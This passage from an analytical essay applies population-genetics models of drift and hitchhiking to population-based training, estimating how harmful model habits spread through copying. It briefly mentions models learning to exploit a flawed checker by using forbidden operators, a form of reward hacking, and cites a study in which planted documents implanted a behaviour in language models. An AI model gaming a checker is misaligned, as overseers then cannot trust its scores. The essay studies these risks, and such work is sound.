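which is 49 for eight models and 225 for sixteen. The language-model runs by Xu and colleagues had 82 copies with eight models and 180 with sixteen. If all those copies had been random, the chance of ending with a single original line would have been about 88% in the smaller run and 45% in the larger one. The real copies were not random, since donors had to score well and some were old checkpoints. Still, the number of copies grew only about as fast as the population, while the number needed for a takeover by drift grows with its square. Larger populations are therefore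 less likely to complete a takeover by drift unless training also has more rounds.

### A model that stays the best

Takeover is far faster when one model is better than the others and stays better. Suppose twenty models train under the 20% rule, and one of them and all its copies always rank first. In each round the bottom four copy random members of the top four. The best model gets one new copy on average in the first round and two in the second. Its line then fills the whole top group, so all four copies in each later round come from it. The number of models in the line is

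1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20

and the takeover is complete after six rounds. Chance delays the start slightly, and the exact average is 6.6 rounds. With forty-five models the average is about eight rounds, compared with about 149 for a neutral trait.

Researchers on genetic algorithms have studied this case for decades. In 1991 David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb compared selection rules by their takeover time, which they defined as the time for copies of the best candidate to fill all but one place in the population when nothing but selection acts. For binary tournaments, their approximation is

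(ln N + ln(ln N)) / ln 2

For a population of twenty, the takeover-time formula for tournament selection gives 5.9 rounds. The calculation also applies to the tournaments in population-based training. If a share P of the models belong to the best line, each of the other models has a probability of about P of drawing one of these as its opponent, in which case it loses and copies the winner. The share in the next round is therefore 1 − (1 − P)². Starting from one model in twenty, or 5%, the share rises to 10%, 19%, 34%, 56%, 81% and 96% over six rounds.

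The time selection takes to spread a lasting winner through the population grows with the logarithm of the population size, N. Doubling N adds roughly one round to this time, but it doubles the time for a neutral takeover, which happens by drift.

The speed of a takeover is also evidence about its cause. With twenty models under truncation, only about 2% of neutral takeovers finish within 20 rounds. If a trait spreads from one model to all twenty in seven rounds, drift is a poor explanation. More likely, the trait raised the score or belonged to a model that was better for other reasons.

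*Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients* uses the same reasoning. In repeated samples from patients with a lasting infection, some of the bacteria had changed their genetic fingerprint. These changes took a median of 212 days, and all occurred within 683 days. Drift alone would take much longer, according to the paper's calculations.

### Waiting for the trait to appear

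These times all start when one model already has the trait. If no model has it at the beginning, the wait for it to appear comes on top. Suppose training between copies gives the trait to each model with probability μ per round. A population of N models then produces Nμ new carriers per round, and each succeeds with probability u. The tuberculosis paper gives the average wait for the first successful carrier as

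1/(Nμu)

For a neutral trait, u is 1/N, so the wait is 1/μ rounds regardless of population size. A larger population produces more carriers, but each is less likely to take over.

The wait for a mutation that will take over is often much longer than the takeover itself. *Mating system and speciation I* studies how incompatible mutations build up in geographically separated populations. Self-fertilisation speeds up the spread of a neutral mutation but doesn't affect the wait for one, so it barely changes the total time when mutations are rare.

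Suppose a neutral habit newly appears in one of every thousand models each round. With twenty models and 200 rounds, it arises about four times during the run. A carrier whose line will take over appears once every 1,000 rounds on average, and the takeover then needs about 65 rounds, so the chance that the habit spreads to the whole population before the run ends is about one in eight. If the habit also lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations, the average wait for such a carrier is about 11,000 rounds.

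So drift in runs of this length is mainly a concern for traits that some models have from the start or that training produces fairly often. But a trait that training produces often can also become common without any copying.

### Does the trait need to take over?

One premise in the first section was that the run lasts long enough for a takeover. The run must last that long for the whole population to carry the trait, but it returns only its highest-scoring member, which can carry the trait even if none of the others do.

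The length of a run does not affect the chance that the returned model has a neutral trait, because drift leaves the trait's average share unchanged. If one model in twenty starts with the trait, that chance is 5% whether copying lasts one round or a thousand.

More rounds of copying make the returned model less likely to carry a harmful trait. If one of twenty models carries a trait that lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the developer trains them without any copying and picks the highest scorer, the chance of picking the carrier is about 4.1%. If copying under the 20% rule continues until the trait has either taken over or disappeared, the chance that the returned model carries it is about 0.45%. This assumes that training doesn't create the trait again and that the scores of otherwise equal models vary only by luck.

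Takeover still matters because it leaves the developer no model without the trait to switch to.

### What the family trees show

The family trees mentioned in the first section, one for image generators and one for Atari players, are the best published record of real takeovers. They show each training path and each copy, so readers can see when lines died out. In both trees, only one original line remained at the end.

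Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this partly to the greedy copying rule, which gives each copy only one parent. Some rival branches lasted a long time, which they take as a sign that the method explored several promising solutions before settling on a winner. That may be so, but drift would produce the same pattern, since just two lines normally remain for half of the time it takes to reach a single ancestor. The rivals' long survival does count against the possibility that one initial model was clearly best throughout, because its line would have replaced the others within about ten rounds.

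For the image generators, 200 rounds were probably enough for drift alone to leave one line. The Atari experiments used ten to eighty agents, trained them for 250 million steps and allowed each a copying decision every 1 to 10 million steps, or 25 to 250 decisions per agent. Drift takes about 32 rounds to leave a single line among ten agents and about 266 among eighty. A single ancestor is therefore unremarkable in a small population with frequent copying, but would be strong evidence of selection in a population of eighty with only 25 decisions.

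Knowing that the final models share an initial ancestor also tells a developer little about traits that appeared later. For those traits, the relevant ancestor is the most recent model from which all the final ones descend. Every final model inherited the weights this ancestor had when its line first split, along with any habits stored in them. A habit that arose later in only one branch cannot have reached the whole population by copying. A developer who logs the donor and round of every copy can identify this ancestor exactly and, if its checkpoint still exists, test it for the habit.

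## Traits carried along by better models

If a model spreads because it is good at arithmetic and it also rambles, the rambling spreads with it, an effect called hitchhiking. In most animals and plants, recombination (the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) limits hitchhiking, because some offspring get a useful gene without the harmful one near it. Copying a model's weights involves no such shuffling.

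If an overwritten model can keep its own hyperparameters, good weights can spread without the learning rate that came with them. Habits stored in the weights can't be separated from them in this way.

Most of the calculations so far assumed that models differ only by luck, which is new in every round. Under that assumption, a model with a slightly harmful trait and its descendants have to get through dozens of rounds of comparison before they take over the population, and the trait lowers their chances in each round. If some models are consistently better than others, one model's descendants take over within a few rounds, so a slightly harmful trait has little time to affect the outcome.

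### The best of twenty

Suppose twenty models have fixed scores drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them carries a trait that lowers its score by *a*. Since the ranking never changes, the 20% rule never overwrites the best model, and its copies fill the population in about six rounds. The trait takes over only if its carrier is the best of the twenty.

Let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) the chance that an ordinary model scores below x. The carrier's score has density φ(x + a), and all nineteen others fall below x with probability Φ(x)^19. The carrier's chance of being best is therefore

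P = ∫ φ(x + a) · Φ(x)^19 dx

Because φ(x + a) equals φ(x) · e^(−ax − a²/2), and 20 · φ(x) · Φ(x)^19 is the density of M, the highest of twenty ordinary scores, this is the same as

P = (1/20) · E[e^(−aM − a²/2)] ≈ (1 − a · E[M]) / 20

where E means the average. The average of M is about 1.87. For a = 0.1, the approximation gives 4.07% and the full expression 4.13%. The formula is easy to check for two models, where the carrier wins with probability Φ(−0.1/√2), or 47.2%. The average maximum of two draws is 0.564, and the approximation also gives 47.2%.

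The best of twenty models leads the runner-up by 0.46 standard deviations on average, and lowering its score by 0.1 standard deviations would drop it from first place only about one time in six. The trait's chance of taking over therefore falls only from 5% to about 4.1%. When scores are redrawn at random each round, the same trait under the same copying rule has a chance of about 0.5%.

The table compares the two cases under the 20% rule.

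| Models | Cost in standard deviations | Chance relative to a neutral trait, lasting differences | Same, new luck each round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.02 | 96% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 83% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 95% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 78% | practically zero |

A larger population protects well against drift but hardly at all against hitchhiking. When differences between models last, copying also removes no more of the harmful traits than training twenty models separately and keeping the best one.

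Helpful traits are also less likely to take over when differences between models last. A trait that raises the score by 0.1 standard deviations has an 18% chance of taking over a population of twenty models if score differences come from new random luck each round, but only a 6% chance if they persist from round to round.

The calculation assumes that the program measures scores without error, that training doesn't change the ranking, and that the trait is equally likely to arise in a good or a bad model. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a trait lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations but tends to arise under training settings that raise it by 0.5. A model with the trait then has about a 10% chance of being the best of twenty, twice the 5% expected by chance.

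A trait's harm also has to be compared with how much the models differ in lasting skill. If their lasting skill has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rambling habit, which lowers a model's score by half a point, takes over the population 91% as often as a neutral trait. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the figure is 61%. A longer test doesn't help much, because it removes luck from the scores but leaves the differences in skill.

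In real runs, models differ both by luck and in lasting ways. Xu and colleagues got a large gain from copying when they started from poor settings. Part of that gain probably came from copying models with much better settings, whose lead would have lasted. If so, hitchhiking is strongest in the runs where population-based training is most useful.

### Lines that compete

Suppose one model has learned to check its arithmetic and another has learned to stop before the length limit. Copying can't combine the two skills. One line eventually replaces the other, and its models must learn the missing skill themselves in training. William Hill and Alan Robertson showed in 1966 that selection on one gene interferes in this way with selection on others that tend to be inherited with it. Geneticists call this Hill-Robertson interference, or clonal interference when whole lines of clones compete.

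*Inbreeding in artificial selection programmes* (Robertson, 1961) describes a related effect in livestock. Families differ in the trait the breeder selects for, so the breeder takes more parents from some families than from others. This can make the effective population size smaller than the number of parents. The effect grows with the intensity of selection and the heritability of the trait. Inbreeding due to an outstanding animal may keep rising for several generations after the breeder has used that animal.

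Inherited advantages have this effect because they add up over generations. An animal passes on half of its genes, so a family's 10% advantage in offspring shrinks to roughly 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, for a total of about 20%. A copied model passes on all of its lasting skill, so its line's advantage fades only as training changes the models or the competition improves. If a fraction c of the advantage survives each round, the total is 1/(1 − c) times the first round's advantage, which is twice as much for c = 0.5 and ten times as much for c = 0.9. At c = 1, the total grows without limit and the best line takes over.

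A rough formula for binary tournaments, calculated here for large populations with weak lasting differences, is

Ne ≈ (N − 1) / (1 + W · (1/(1 − c)² − 1))

where W is the variance in expected copies per round that comes from lasting skill. If lasting skill makes up a quarter of the variance in scores, W is about 0.08. With a hundred models and c = 0.5, Ne falls from 99 to about 80. The formula fails when c is close to 1, because one line can then take over before its advantage has had time to fade.

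### How costly a passenger can be

Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, work out which harmful mutations ("passengers") can spread through a population of clones by hitchhiking with helpful ones ("drivers").

Their argument compares two times. Selection removes a passenger that costs s_d per generation in about 1/s_d generations, because carriers lose ground to otherwise identical members without it. Meanwhile, one member of the present population will become the ancestor of the whole future population. Let T_c be the time until that member's line is safe from extinction, which can be well before the line has filled the population. A passenger can fix only if it sits in the future ancestor and escapes removal for about T_c generations. It therefore spreads almost like a neutral mutation if

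s_d is well below 1/T_c

and almost never if s_d is well above it.

Without drivers, T_c is about 2N, and the condition becomes the usual rule for nearly neutral traits. Drivers shorten T_c, so more harmful passengers can take over. In the twenty-model example, the best line is safe within about six rounds, which puts the limit near 1/6, or 17% fewer copies per round. Under the 20% rule, a trait that lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations leaves about 5.6% fewer copies per round. This is well below the limit, which is consistent with the trait having 83% of a neutral trait's chance of taking over. Only the argument about time applies to such a small group, since most of Good and Desai's formulas are for populations so large that their passengers could never fix by drift.

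If drivers are rare enough to spread one at a time, T_c is the average wait for the next successful driver, 1/(2N · U_b · s_b). Here U_b is the rate at which drivers arise per member per generation and s_b is their advantage. A passenger with a smaller effect than the driver then fixes at the following rate, relative to a neutral mutation:

(1 − (s_d/s_b)²) / (1 + s_d · T_c)

In a population of a million organisms, where driver mutations arise once per billion births and each gives a 1% advantage, one that takes over appears about every 50,000 generations. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.001% then fixes at 67% of the neutral rate, compared with about one 24-millionth of the neutral rate under drift alone. In a population of two million, successful drivers appear twice as often, and the harmful mutation fixes at 80% of the neutral rate. The larger population therefore accumulates more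 harmful mutations, the opposite of what happens under drift alone.

In this case, most successful passengers arise before the driver. The driver then arises in a member that already carries the harmful mutation, and the two spread together. The equivalent in training would be a model that picks up a bad habit, performs slightly worse because of it for several rounds, and then learns something valuable.

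In very large populations, many drivers compete at once, and T_c is about ln(s_b/U_b)/s_b, which barely depends on population size. With a 1% advantage and one driver per 100,000 births, T_c is about 690 generations, and passengers with a disadvantage of up to roughly 0.14% spread almost freely. This requires strong drivers. When adaptation consists of very many tiny improvements, a larger population slightly lowers the limit on how harmful such passengers can be.

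Moderately harmful traits can do more damage than the milder ones that spread most easily alongside helpful traits. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, simulated 10,000 clones with both helpful and harmful mutations. When helpful mutations were plentiful, many harmful ones fixed along with them, but most of these reduced fitness by less than 1%. Harmful mutations slowed adaptation most when their average effect was moderate. In one set of runs, the worst result came when they reduced fitness by an average of 2%, equal to the average benefit of helpful mutations, and fitness slowly declined. Selection quickly removes mutations that do more harm, while those with tiny effects do little damage even when they fix.

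That is reassuring only about the score, because a habit that barely affects the score can still seriously harm users. Such a habit is also among the most likely to be carried along by a better model.

### Free riders in evolutionary algorithms

The simplest form of hitchhiking occurs in programs that evolve strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose a string's score is the number of 0s before the first 1. The string 0001001 scores 3, and its last three digits have no effect on the score. When the program copies the string, it copies those digits too, whatever their values. If a mutation later changes the first 1 to a 0, the score jumps from 3 to 6 because the next two digits were already 0s. Researchers call those two 0s free riders.

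Free riders can be useful by luck, as here, but early winners can also carry a population in the wrong direction. *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2018) studies a misleading scoring rule for strings of 100 digits. Strings that begin with 00 score at least 202. Those that begin with 11 score at most 122 until they have about 23 ones in a row at the front, and then they score over 300. In each generation, the program makes a mutated copy of every string, pools the old and new strings, and keeps the best half.

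The proof shows that as the strings get longer, a single string, or a population that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, has a reasonable chance of finding the best solution in a practical number of generations, while a much larger population has almost none. A small population may by chance begin with only "11" strings, which then have time to improve. A large one almost certainly contains some "00" strings, and their copies take over before any "11" string has built up its long row of ones.

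Chen and colleagues chose an artificial scoring rule to make large populations fail. Still, the proof shows that under this rule, adding members makes a takeover by the wrong line more certain, as in the population-based training runs that fixed on low learning rates too early.

### Evidence from yeast

Yeast can reproduce by cloning or by mating, which lets researchers compare evolution with and without recombination. In *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016) grew twelve populations that reproduced only by cloning and six that also mated every 90 generations. Each started from a single clone and evolved for about 1,000 generations. The researchers sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations and found an average of 44 new mutations per population.

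In the cloning populations, groups of unrelated mutations rose and fell together. Among mutations common enough to detect, those that changed a protein were about as likely to fix as those that didn't, so selection hardly favored one kind over the other. In the mating populations, fewer mutations fixed, and nearly all of those changed a protein. The mating populations also adapted faster.

McDonald and colleagues measured the effect of each mutation separately by crossing evolved yeast with its ancestor. This scattered the mutations over many genomes, and the researchers tracked how common each one was over 70 generations. Every group of mutations that had taken over a cloning population contained at least one helpful mutation, and some also contained clearly harmful ones. They found no harmful mutation that had fixed in a mating population. One mutation that did fix there harmed the ancestor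 but helped the evolved yeast in which it had spread.

This is good evidence that harmful hitchhiking mutations can spread through an entire clonal population and that recombination prevents this. It is less clear how common harmful hitchhikers are. Buskirk and colleagues measured the fitness effects of 116 mutations from clonal yeast populations and found that only about 3% of the hitchhikers were significantly harmful. Just one mutation lowered fitness by more than 1%, and about 80% seemed neutral.

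In *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects*, Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues (2024) offer a way to reconcile the two results. They measured the growth of tens of thousands of tiny yeast colonies under a microscope, using lines that had collected mutations for 2,000 generations with very little selection. About 60% of the lines grew at a different rate from their ancestor, although a typical line had only about four single-letter changes to its DNA.

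They estimate from these data that 7.5% of such mutations slow growth by more than 1% and another 88% slow it by less. Ordinary tests would miss most of the second group, so a mutation that looks neutral may be slightly harmful, and several together could slow growth noticeably.

The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Plavskin and colleagues' best estimate is that 6% of the mutations have no effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 94%. Their data are consistent with many mutations being very slightly harmful, but don't rule out that most are neutral. The estimate also covers new mutations in general, whereas hitchhikers have already survived some selection, so harmful mutations should be rarer among them.

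The result also depends on which mutations researchers examine. In an experiment on evolving fluorescent proteins, *Mistranslation Reduces Mutation Load in Evolving Proteins* examined 14 mutations that had each become common in only one of several parallel populations. It classed ten as harmful because they later became less common than expected. The sample was small, and the researchers chose these mutations because they expected to find hitchhikers among them. A mutation that becomes common in every population is more likely to be useful. By the same reasoning, a habit that appears in the winner of only one of several repeated training runs is a better candidate for a hitchhiker than one that all the winners share.

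### Costs that turn into benefits

A harmful trait may not stay harmful. *From Bad to Good* followed this process in simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules, each a string of 76 chemical letters. A molecule's fitness depended on how closely its predicted folded shape matched a target. The molecules copied themselves with errors for up to 5,000 generations.

For every initially harmful mutation that fixed, the program took each molecule on the line of descent from the mutation's first carrier to the common ancestor of the later carriers, reversed the mutation, and recalculated the fitness. If the reversal lowered a molecule's fitness, the mutation had become helpful.

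About 80% of the initially harmful mutations that fixed did so because later mutations had reversed their effect. The paper counted a mutation as a hitchhiker if it never became helpful but the molecule carrying it ended up at least as fit as the one in which it arose. It attributed the remaining cases to drift. Among mutations on the winning line that did not fix, the effect had reversed in only about a quarter.

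Kimura's formula assumes that a mutation's effect on fitness stays constant, so reversals can make it badly wrong. At one of the higher mutation rates, about one harmful mutation in 9,000 fixed. Those that fixed initially reduced fitness by 6.7% on average, and the formula gives a mutation that harmful a chance of about 10⁻³¹. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because mutations less harmful than average are far more likely to fix by drift. Reversals depended on frequent mutation, since the second change has to arrive before selection removes the first.

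Neural networks may meet that condition more easily than most organisms, because training changes the weights thousands of times between copies. For example, a habit of writing long answers could lower a model's score at first, then raise it once the model learns to use the extra text to check its work. No one seems to have measured how often this happens in populations of models. If it is common, the harm a trait does when it first appears poorly predicts whether it will spread, and removing the trait later could damage skills that depend on it.

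### Drift or selection?

Hitchhiking involves both selection and chance. The program selects a model to copy because it scores well, but the model's other traits are largely due to chance. Whether a slightly harmful trait spreads is nearly as random as under drift, even though the program copies only better-scoring models.

Population geneticists usually distinguish drift from hitchhiking. Neher (2013) limits genetic drift to random changes caused by non-heritable differences in offspring number. A model that gains a copy through one lucky evaluation contributes to drift in this sense, but a model that is consistently better does not. Random changes caused by hitchhiking are usually called genetic draft, which Good and Desai treat as a second source of chance alongside drift.

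Like drift, draft doesn't make a harmful trait more common on average, as long as the trait is no more likely to arise in good models than in bad ones.

Hitchhiking spreads harmful traits much faster than drift does, and different measures prevent it. Larger populations and longer tests make drift much less likely to spread a harmful trait, but they do little against hitchhiking. A developer who wants to keep a model's skills without its harmful traits has to train those traits away or separate them from the skills, for instance by merging the model's weights with those of another model.

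## What training between copies adds: new traits, bias and accumulation

Most of the calculations so far assume that training does not change a trait between copies. This is the weakest point in the analogy with genetics. Genes mutate rarely and without regard to whether the mutation would be useful. Gradient training changes every model in every round, often over thousands of steps, and moves all the models toward the same objective. If training gives all twenty models in a population the same habit, the habit has spread without drift or selection between models.

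How training changes a habit depends on the objective. If the checker for the arithmetic games accepts forbidden operators, breaking the rules earns reward during training, and each model can learn to do it independently. Rambling that leaves an answer unfinished earns nothing, so training tends to remove it whether or not the program ever overwrites the model. Insults in the reasoning don't affect reward, but training might still add or remove them as a side effect of learning something else.

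Shared data can also give every model the same trait. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents taught these models a rare behaviour, even though the largest models saw twenty times more text than the smallest. If all members of a population train on such documents, each can learn the behaviour without copying it from another.

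### Gaining and losing a trait

Let m be the chance per round that training gives the trait to a model without it, and n the chance that training removes it from a model that has it. If the trait doesn't affect the score, the average share of carriers changes from x to

x′ = x(1 − n) + (1 − x)m

in each round. Starting from no carriers, the average share after t rounds is

x(t) = m/(m + n) · (1 − (1 − m − n)^t)

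which approaches m/(m + n). Random copying makes no difference to this average, because drift has no direction.

Suppose that in each round, training gives the habit to 2% of the models that lack it and never removes it. After 200 rounds, an average of 98% of the models have it. Even if the program never copied a model, all twenty would have the habit in about 70% of runs.

If the habit arises at a rate of 0.1%, on average only 18% of the models have it after 200 rounds. Without copying, the chance that all twenty have it is about one in 10¹⁵. With copying, a neutral habit takes over in about one run in eight, as calculated earlier, because copying makes the models in each run much more alike.

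Training can also remove a habit before it takes over. Suppose one of twenty models has a neutral habit, and each round training has a 5% chance of removing it from each model that has it but never creates it. After 66 rounds, about the length of a neutral takeover, the average number of models with the habit has fallen from 1 to 0.034. The chance that all twenty have it by then is at most about one in 600. Even a habit that all twenty models share can be lost, since training can remove it from one model and the program can then copy that model.

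### The long-run odds

If training rarely adds or removes the trait, at almost any moment either every model has it or none does. McCandlish and colleagues describe this kind of evolution as a series of "sequential fixations", in which each new variant takes over or disappears before the next one arises.

A population without the trait produces N · m new carriers per round, and each takes over with probability u₋. A population of carriers produces N · n models without the trait per round, and each of those takes over with probability u₊. Over a very long time the population must switch equally often in both directions, so

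(time with the trait) / (time without it) = (m/n) · (u₋/u₊)

With Kimura's formula, u₋/u₊ is e^(−2Ne|s|(N − 1)/N). The long-run odds of carrying the trait are therefore about

(m/n) · e^(−2Ne|s|)

A population of twenty models under the 20% truncation rule has an effective size Ne of about 35. If training adds and removes a trait equally often, the trait is present about 32% of the time when it lowers the score by 0.02 standard deviations, and about 2.5% of the time when it lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations. If training is ten times as likely to add the more harmful trait as to remove it, that trait is present 20% of the time. These figures include the factor (N − 1)/N. Without it, the last two would be 2.0% and 17%.

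A bias of about 40 to 1 would cancel selection against the more harmful trait, so that the trait was present half the time. In a population of a hundred models, the bias would have to be about 120 million to 1.

The argument also holds beyond Wright-Fisher copying. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) proves a link between fixation probabilities and the long-run distribution for any fixed replacement rule, in the limit of rare mutation. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* uses the same principle for more than two variants. Each variant's long-run share is proportional to its share under mutation alone, multiplied by an exponential of its fitness that gets steeper as Ne increases.

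*Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* describes an exact parallel between evolution and physics, in which population size corresponds to the inverse of temperature. A small population is like a hot material, whose particles spend much of their time in states they would rarely occupy when cold. Selection affects a small population only weakly, so mutation bias has more influence on which traits it ends up with.

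In a copying population of intermediate size, such a bias can keep turnover high even when selection acts against the harmful variant. Charlesworth and Jain (2014), in *Purifying selection, drift and reversible mutation with arbitrarily high mutation rates*, find that variants can then replace one another about as fast as they would without selection, or even faster. In the twenty-model example, a trait that lowers a model's score by 0.02 standard deviations and has a tenfold bias in its favour takes over and disappears again about 28% more often than a neutral trait with the same bias. This happens because selection makes the population spend more time without the trait, which gives training more opportunities to produce it again. Frequent takeovers are therefore weak evidence that a trait is harmless.

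The long-run odds are of little use for predicting a run of 200 rounds. If training adds and removes the more harmful trait once per 10,000 rounds in each model, the odds take roughly 2,700 rounds to settle. In a real run with such rare changes, whether some models had the trait at the start matters far more than the long-run odds.

### When training changes a trait often

Charlesworth and Jain's condition for the long-run formula, converted to organisms with one copy of each gene, is that 2Ne times the mutation rate be about 0.1 or less. For twenty models under truncation, this means training must add the trait to a given model no more than about once in 700 rounds. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* (2013) instead requires, for a single trait, a rate well below 1/(Ne · ln Ne), which is about once in 120 rounds here. More harmful traits need a stricter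 limit.

For higher rates, Charlesworth and Jain use a formula that Sewall Wright derived in the 1930s. For models, the long-run probability of finding a share x of carriers is proportional to

e^(−2Ne|s|x) · x^(2Ne·m − 1) · (1 − x)^(2Ne·n − 1)

If 2Ne·m and 2Ne·n are both below 1, usually either nearly all the models are carriers or nearly none are. If both are above 1, the population is usually a mix of carriers and non-carriers, and training has more influence than drift. The boundary is one change per model about every 69 rounds in a population of twenty, and about every 336 rounds in a population of a hundred. Drift is slower in a larger population, so rarer changes are enough to outweigh it.

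The table gives the average share of carriers for a trait that lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations in a population of twenty.

| How often training gives the trait to a model without it | Training removes it equally often | Training removes it a tenth as often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very rarely | 2.5% | 20% |
| Once in 1,000 rounds | 4.4% | 21% |
| Once in 100 rounds | 19% | 45% |
| Once in 20 rounds | 38% | 79% |
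| Any rate, with no effect on the score | 50% | 91% |

The three middle rows come from Wright's formula, which treats the share of carriers as continuous and gives values that are slightly too low for very rare changes.

The same selection that keeps a trait that rarely arises out of 97.5% of populations has only a modest effect on one that arises every 20 rounds. But a tenfold bias toward a harmful trait should be unusual unless training and copying reward different things. For example, a model may keep improving on its training examples while getting worse on the separate examples used for the score. Every member can overfit in this way at about the same time. The rates m and n also change during a run, since a model may become able to exploit a flawed checker only after learning other skills.

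A larger population doesn't eliminate such traits. In a very large one, the share of carriers settles near m/|s| if m is much smaller than |s|, a level geneticists call mutation-selection balance. For the more harmful trait in the examples and m = 0.1%, the share is about 1.8%. In a population of a hundred models, about two would typically have the trait, even though it would almost never take over.

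Some inherited traits in biology change quickly too. Charlesworth and Jain developed their analysis partly for chemical tags on DNA, which can last for several generations but appear and disappear far more often than DNA mutates. Many habits of trained networks are probably more like these tags than like genes. Nobody seems to have published values of m and n for a habit such as rambling, so it isn't clear which row of the table applies.

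### Gradient steps as selection

From the copying program's point of view, a round of training is a biased mutation. But the bias itself can be described as selection on a different criterion. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, derives gradient methods from the mathematics of evolution. Imagine a cloud of slightly different networks around the current weights, with some reproducing more than others. The average of the cloud moves by

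(variance of the cloud) × (gradient of the logarithm of fitness)

This has the form of a gradient step with the variance as the learning rate. Grimmer notes that Whitelam and colleagues (2021) had already shown that random weight changes, accepted or rejected according to their effect on the loss, approximate gradient descent with added noise.

The correspondence is exact only if random noise is added to standard training methods, in an amount that depends on the mutation rate and on how the variance changes. Adam, a widely used method, also needs a change to its momentum term, which carries part of each update over to the next. Most real training runs lack these changes, so they don't simulate evolution faithfully.

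The derivation still helps to answer the objection that mutation has no direction. Training and copying can be seen as selection at two levels, where training selects by the training loss between copies and copying selects by the score. They reinforce each other when these criteria agree. When the criteria conflict, training has the advantage of acting on every model in every round, while copying under the 20% rule changes only a fifth of them.

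Training pushes directly only on behaviour that affects its loss. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a precise version of this for next-word prediction. A model can treat two situations as identical without increasing its best possible loss if both give the same next-word probabilities in the training contexts. Pressure toward simpler models tends to remove the distinctions that help prediction least.

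Dalla Riva tested the theory on small language models trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. The situations to distinguish were the different languages. The theory also covers competition between models, which can preserve a distinction that training neglects, but only if models inherit it, differ in it and are selected for it. By the same reasoning, training does not directly strengthen or weaken a habit that appears only in situations missing from the training data. Drift can affect such habits the most, provided that side effects of other learning don't change them too often.

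### Many small costs

A population can acquire many slightly harmful traits even if each is rare. Neutral traits take over at rate m whatever the population size, and harmful ones take over less often. With twenty models under truncation selection, the rate is about 0.68m for traits that lower performance by 0.02 standard deviations and 0.09m for traits that lower it by 0.1.

Suppose training can produce a thousand bad habits. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given model in a given round, and each lowers a model's score by 0.02 standard deviations. If the habits spread independently, about nine of them have time to take over in a run of 200 rounds. Together they lower the score by 0.18 standard deviations, which on the logic-puzzle test is about a third of a percentage point if models otherwise differ only by luck. Developers watching the score would probably not notice.

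In this example, the habits accumulate because of training, not copying. A model trained alone for 200 rounds would pick up about 20 of the thousand habits, and selection during copying slightly lowers the average. Copying leads the models to share many of their habits, whereas twenty models trained separately would mostly have different ones.

Biologists call a related process Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist H. J. Muller, who described it in 1964. In a population without sexual reproduction, the best class consists of the members with the fewest harmful mutations. Chance can eliminate this class, and each such loss is called a click of the ratchet. The next-best class then takes its place, and the population cannot recover what it has lost without recombination or reverse mutations.

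According to *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013), the average size of the best class is

N · e^(−U/|s|)

where U is the rate of harmful mutations per member per generation and |s| is the cost of each. Clicks are frequent when this size multiplied by |s| is small. In the example of the thousand habits, U is 0.1. Even if each habit cost 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.02, the best class would contain only about three of the twenty models, and the product would be about 0.2.

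*Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2012) gives an example with 50 million organisms, the same U and a 1% fitness loss per mutation. The best class has about 2,270 members, and multiplying that by the fitness loss gives about 23, so clicks are rare. According to *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime* (2023), the wait between clicks grows exponentially with a power of the population size under some conditions, but twenty models are too few to benefit much.

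The ratchet is still unlikely to ruin a training run, mainly because training also produces improvements. In *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2011) calculated what share of mutations must be beneficial for fitness to hold steady. If helpful and harmful mutations have effects of the same size, half is enough even without selection. With selection, the required share can be much lower. In one approximation, a quarter is enough if U/|s| is at most 48 · ln(N|s|). For 10,000 organisms (N) and effects of 1% (|s|), this allows a mutation rate (U) of more than two per organism per generation.

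Goyal and colleagues also argue that the balance is stable. A poorly adapted population has more possible improvements, so it tends to gain fitness, while a very well adapted one has few left and tends to lose fitness. A training run whose scores are still rising is on the improving side of this balance. The ratchet becomes more relevant late in a run, when scores have levelled off, but only for habits that lower the score.

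The ratchet can also stop because the possible harmful mutations run out. *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* shows that this can happen even without reverse mutations if the number of genes is limited and selection is strong enough relative to each gene's mutation rate. In biology, a fast ratchet can shrink the population, which strengthens drift and speeds up the decline. This process, called mutational meltdown, can't happen in a program that always trains the same number of models. If the program can copy an earlier checkpoint, as in the runs by Xu and colleagues, it can even reverse a click of the ratchet.

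### The drift barrier

Drift can also prevent a population from making small improvements. Michael Lynch proposed this "drift barrier" to explain why organisms don't evolve ever lower mutation rates. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* (James and Jain, 2016) works out the argument for asexual organisms. A variant that acquires fewer harmful mutations leaves fitter descendants, so it takes over more often than a neutral variant. As the mutation rate falls, each further reduction brings a smaller advantage. The rate stops falling once such a variant's chance of taking over is no higher than the neutral 1/N.

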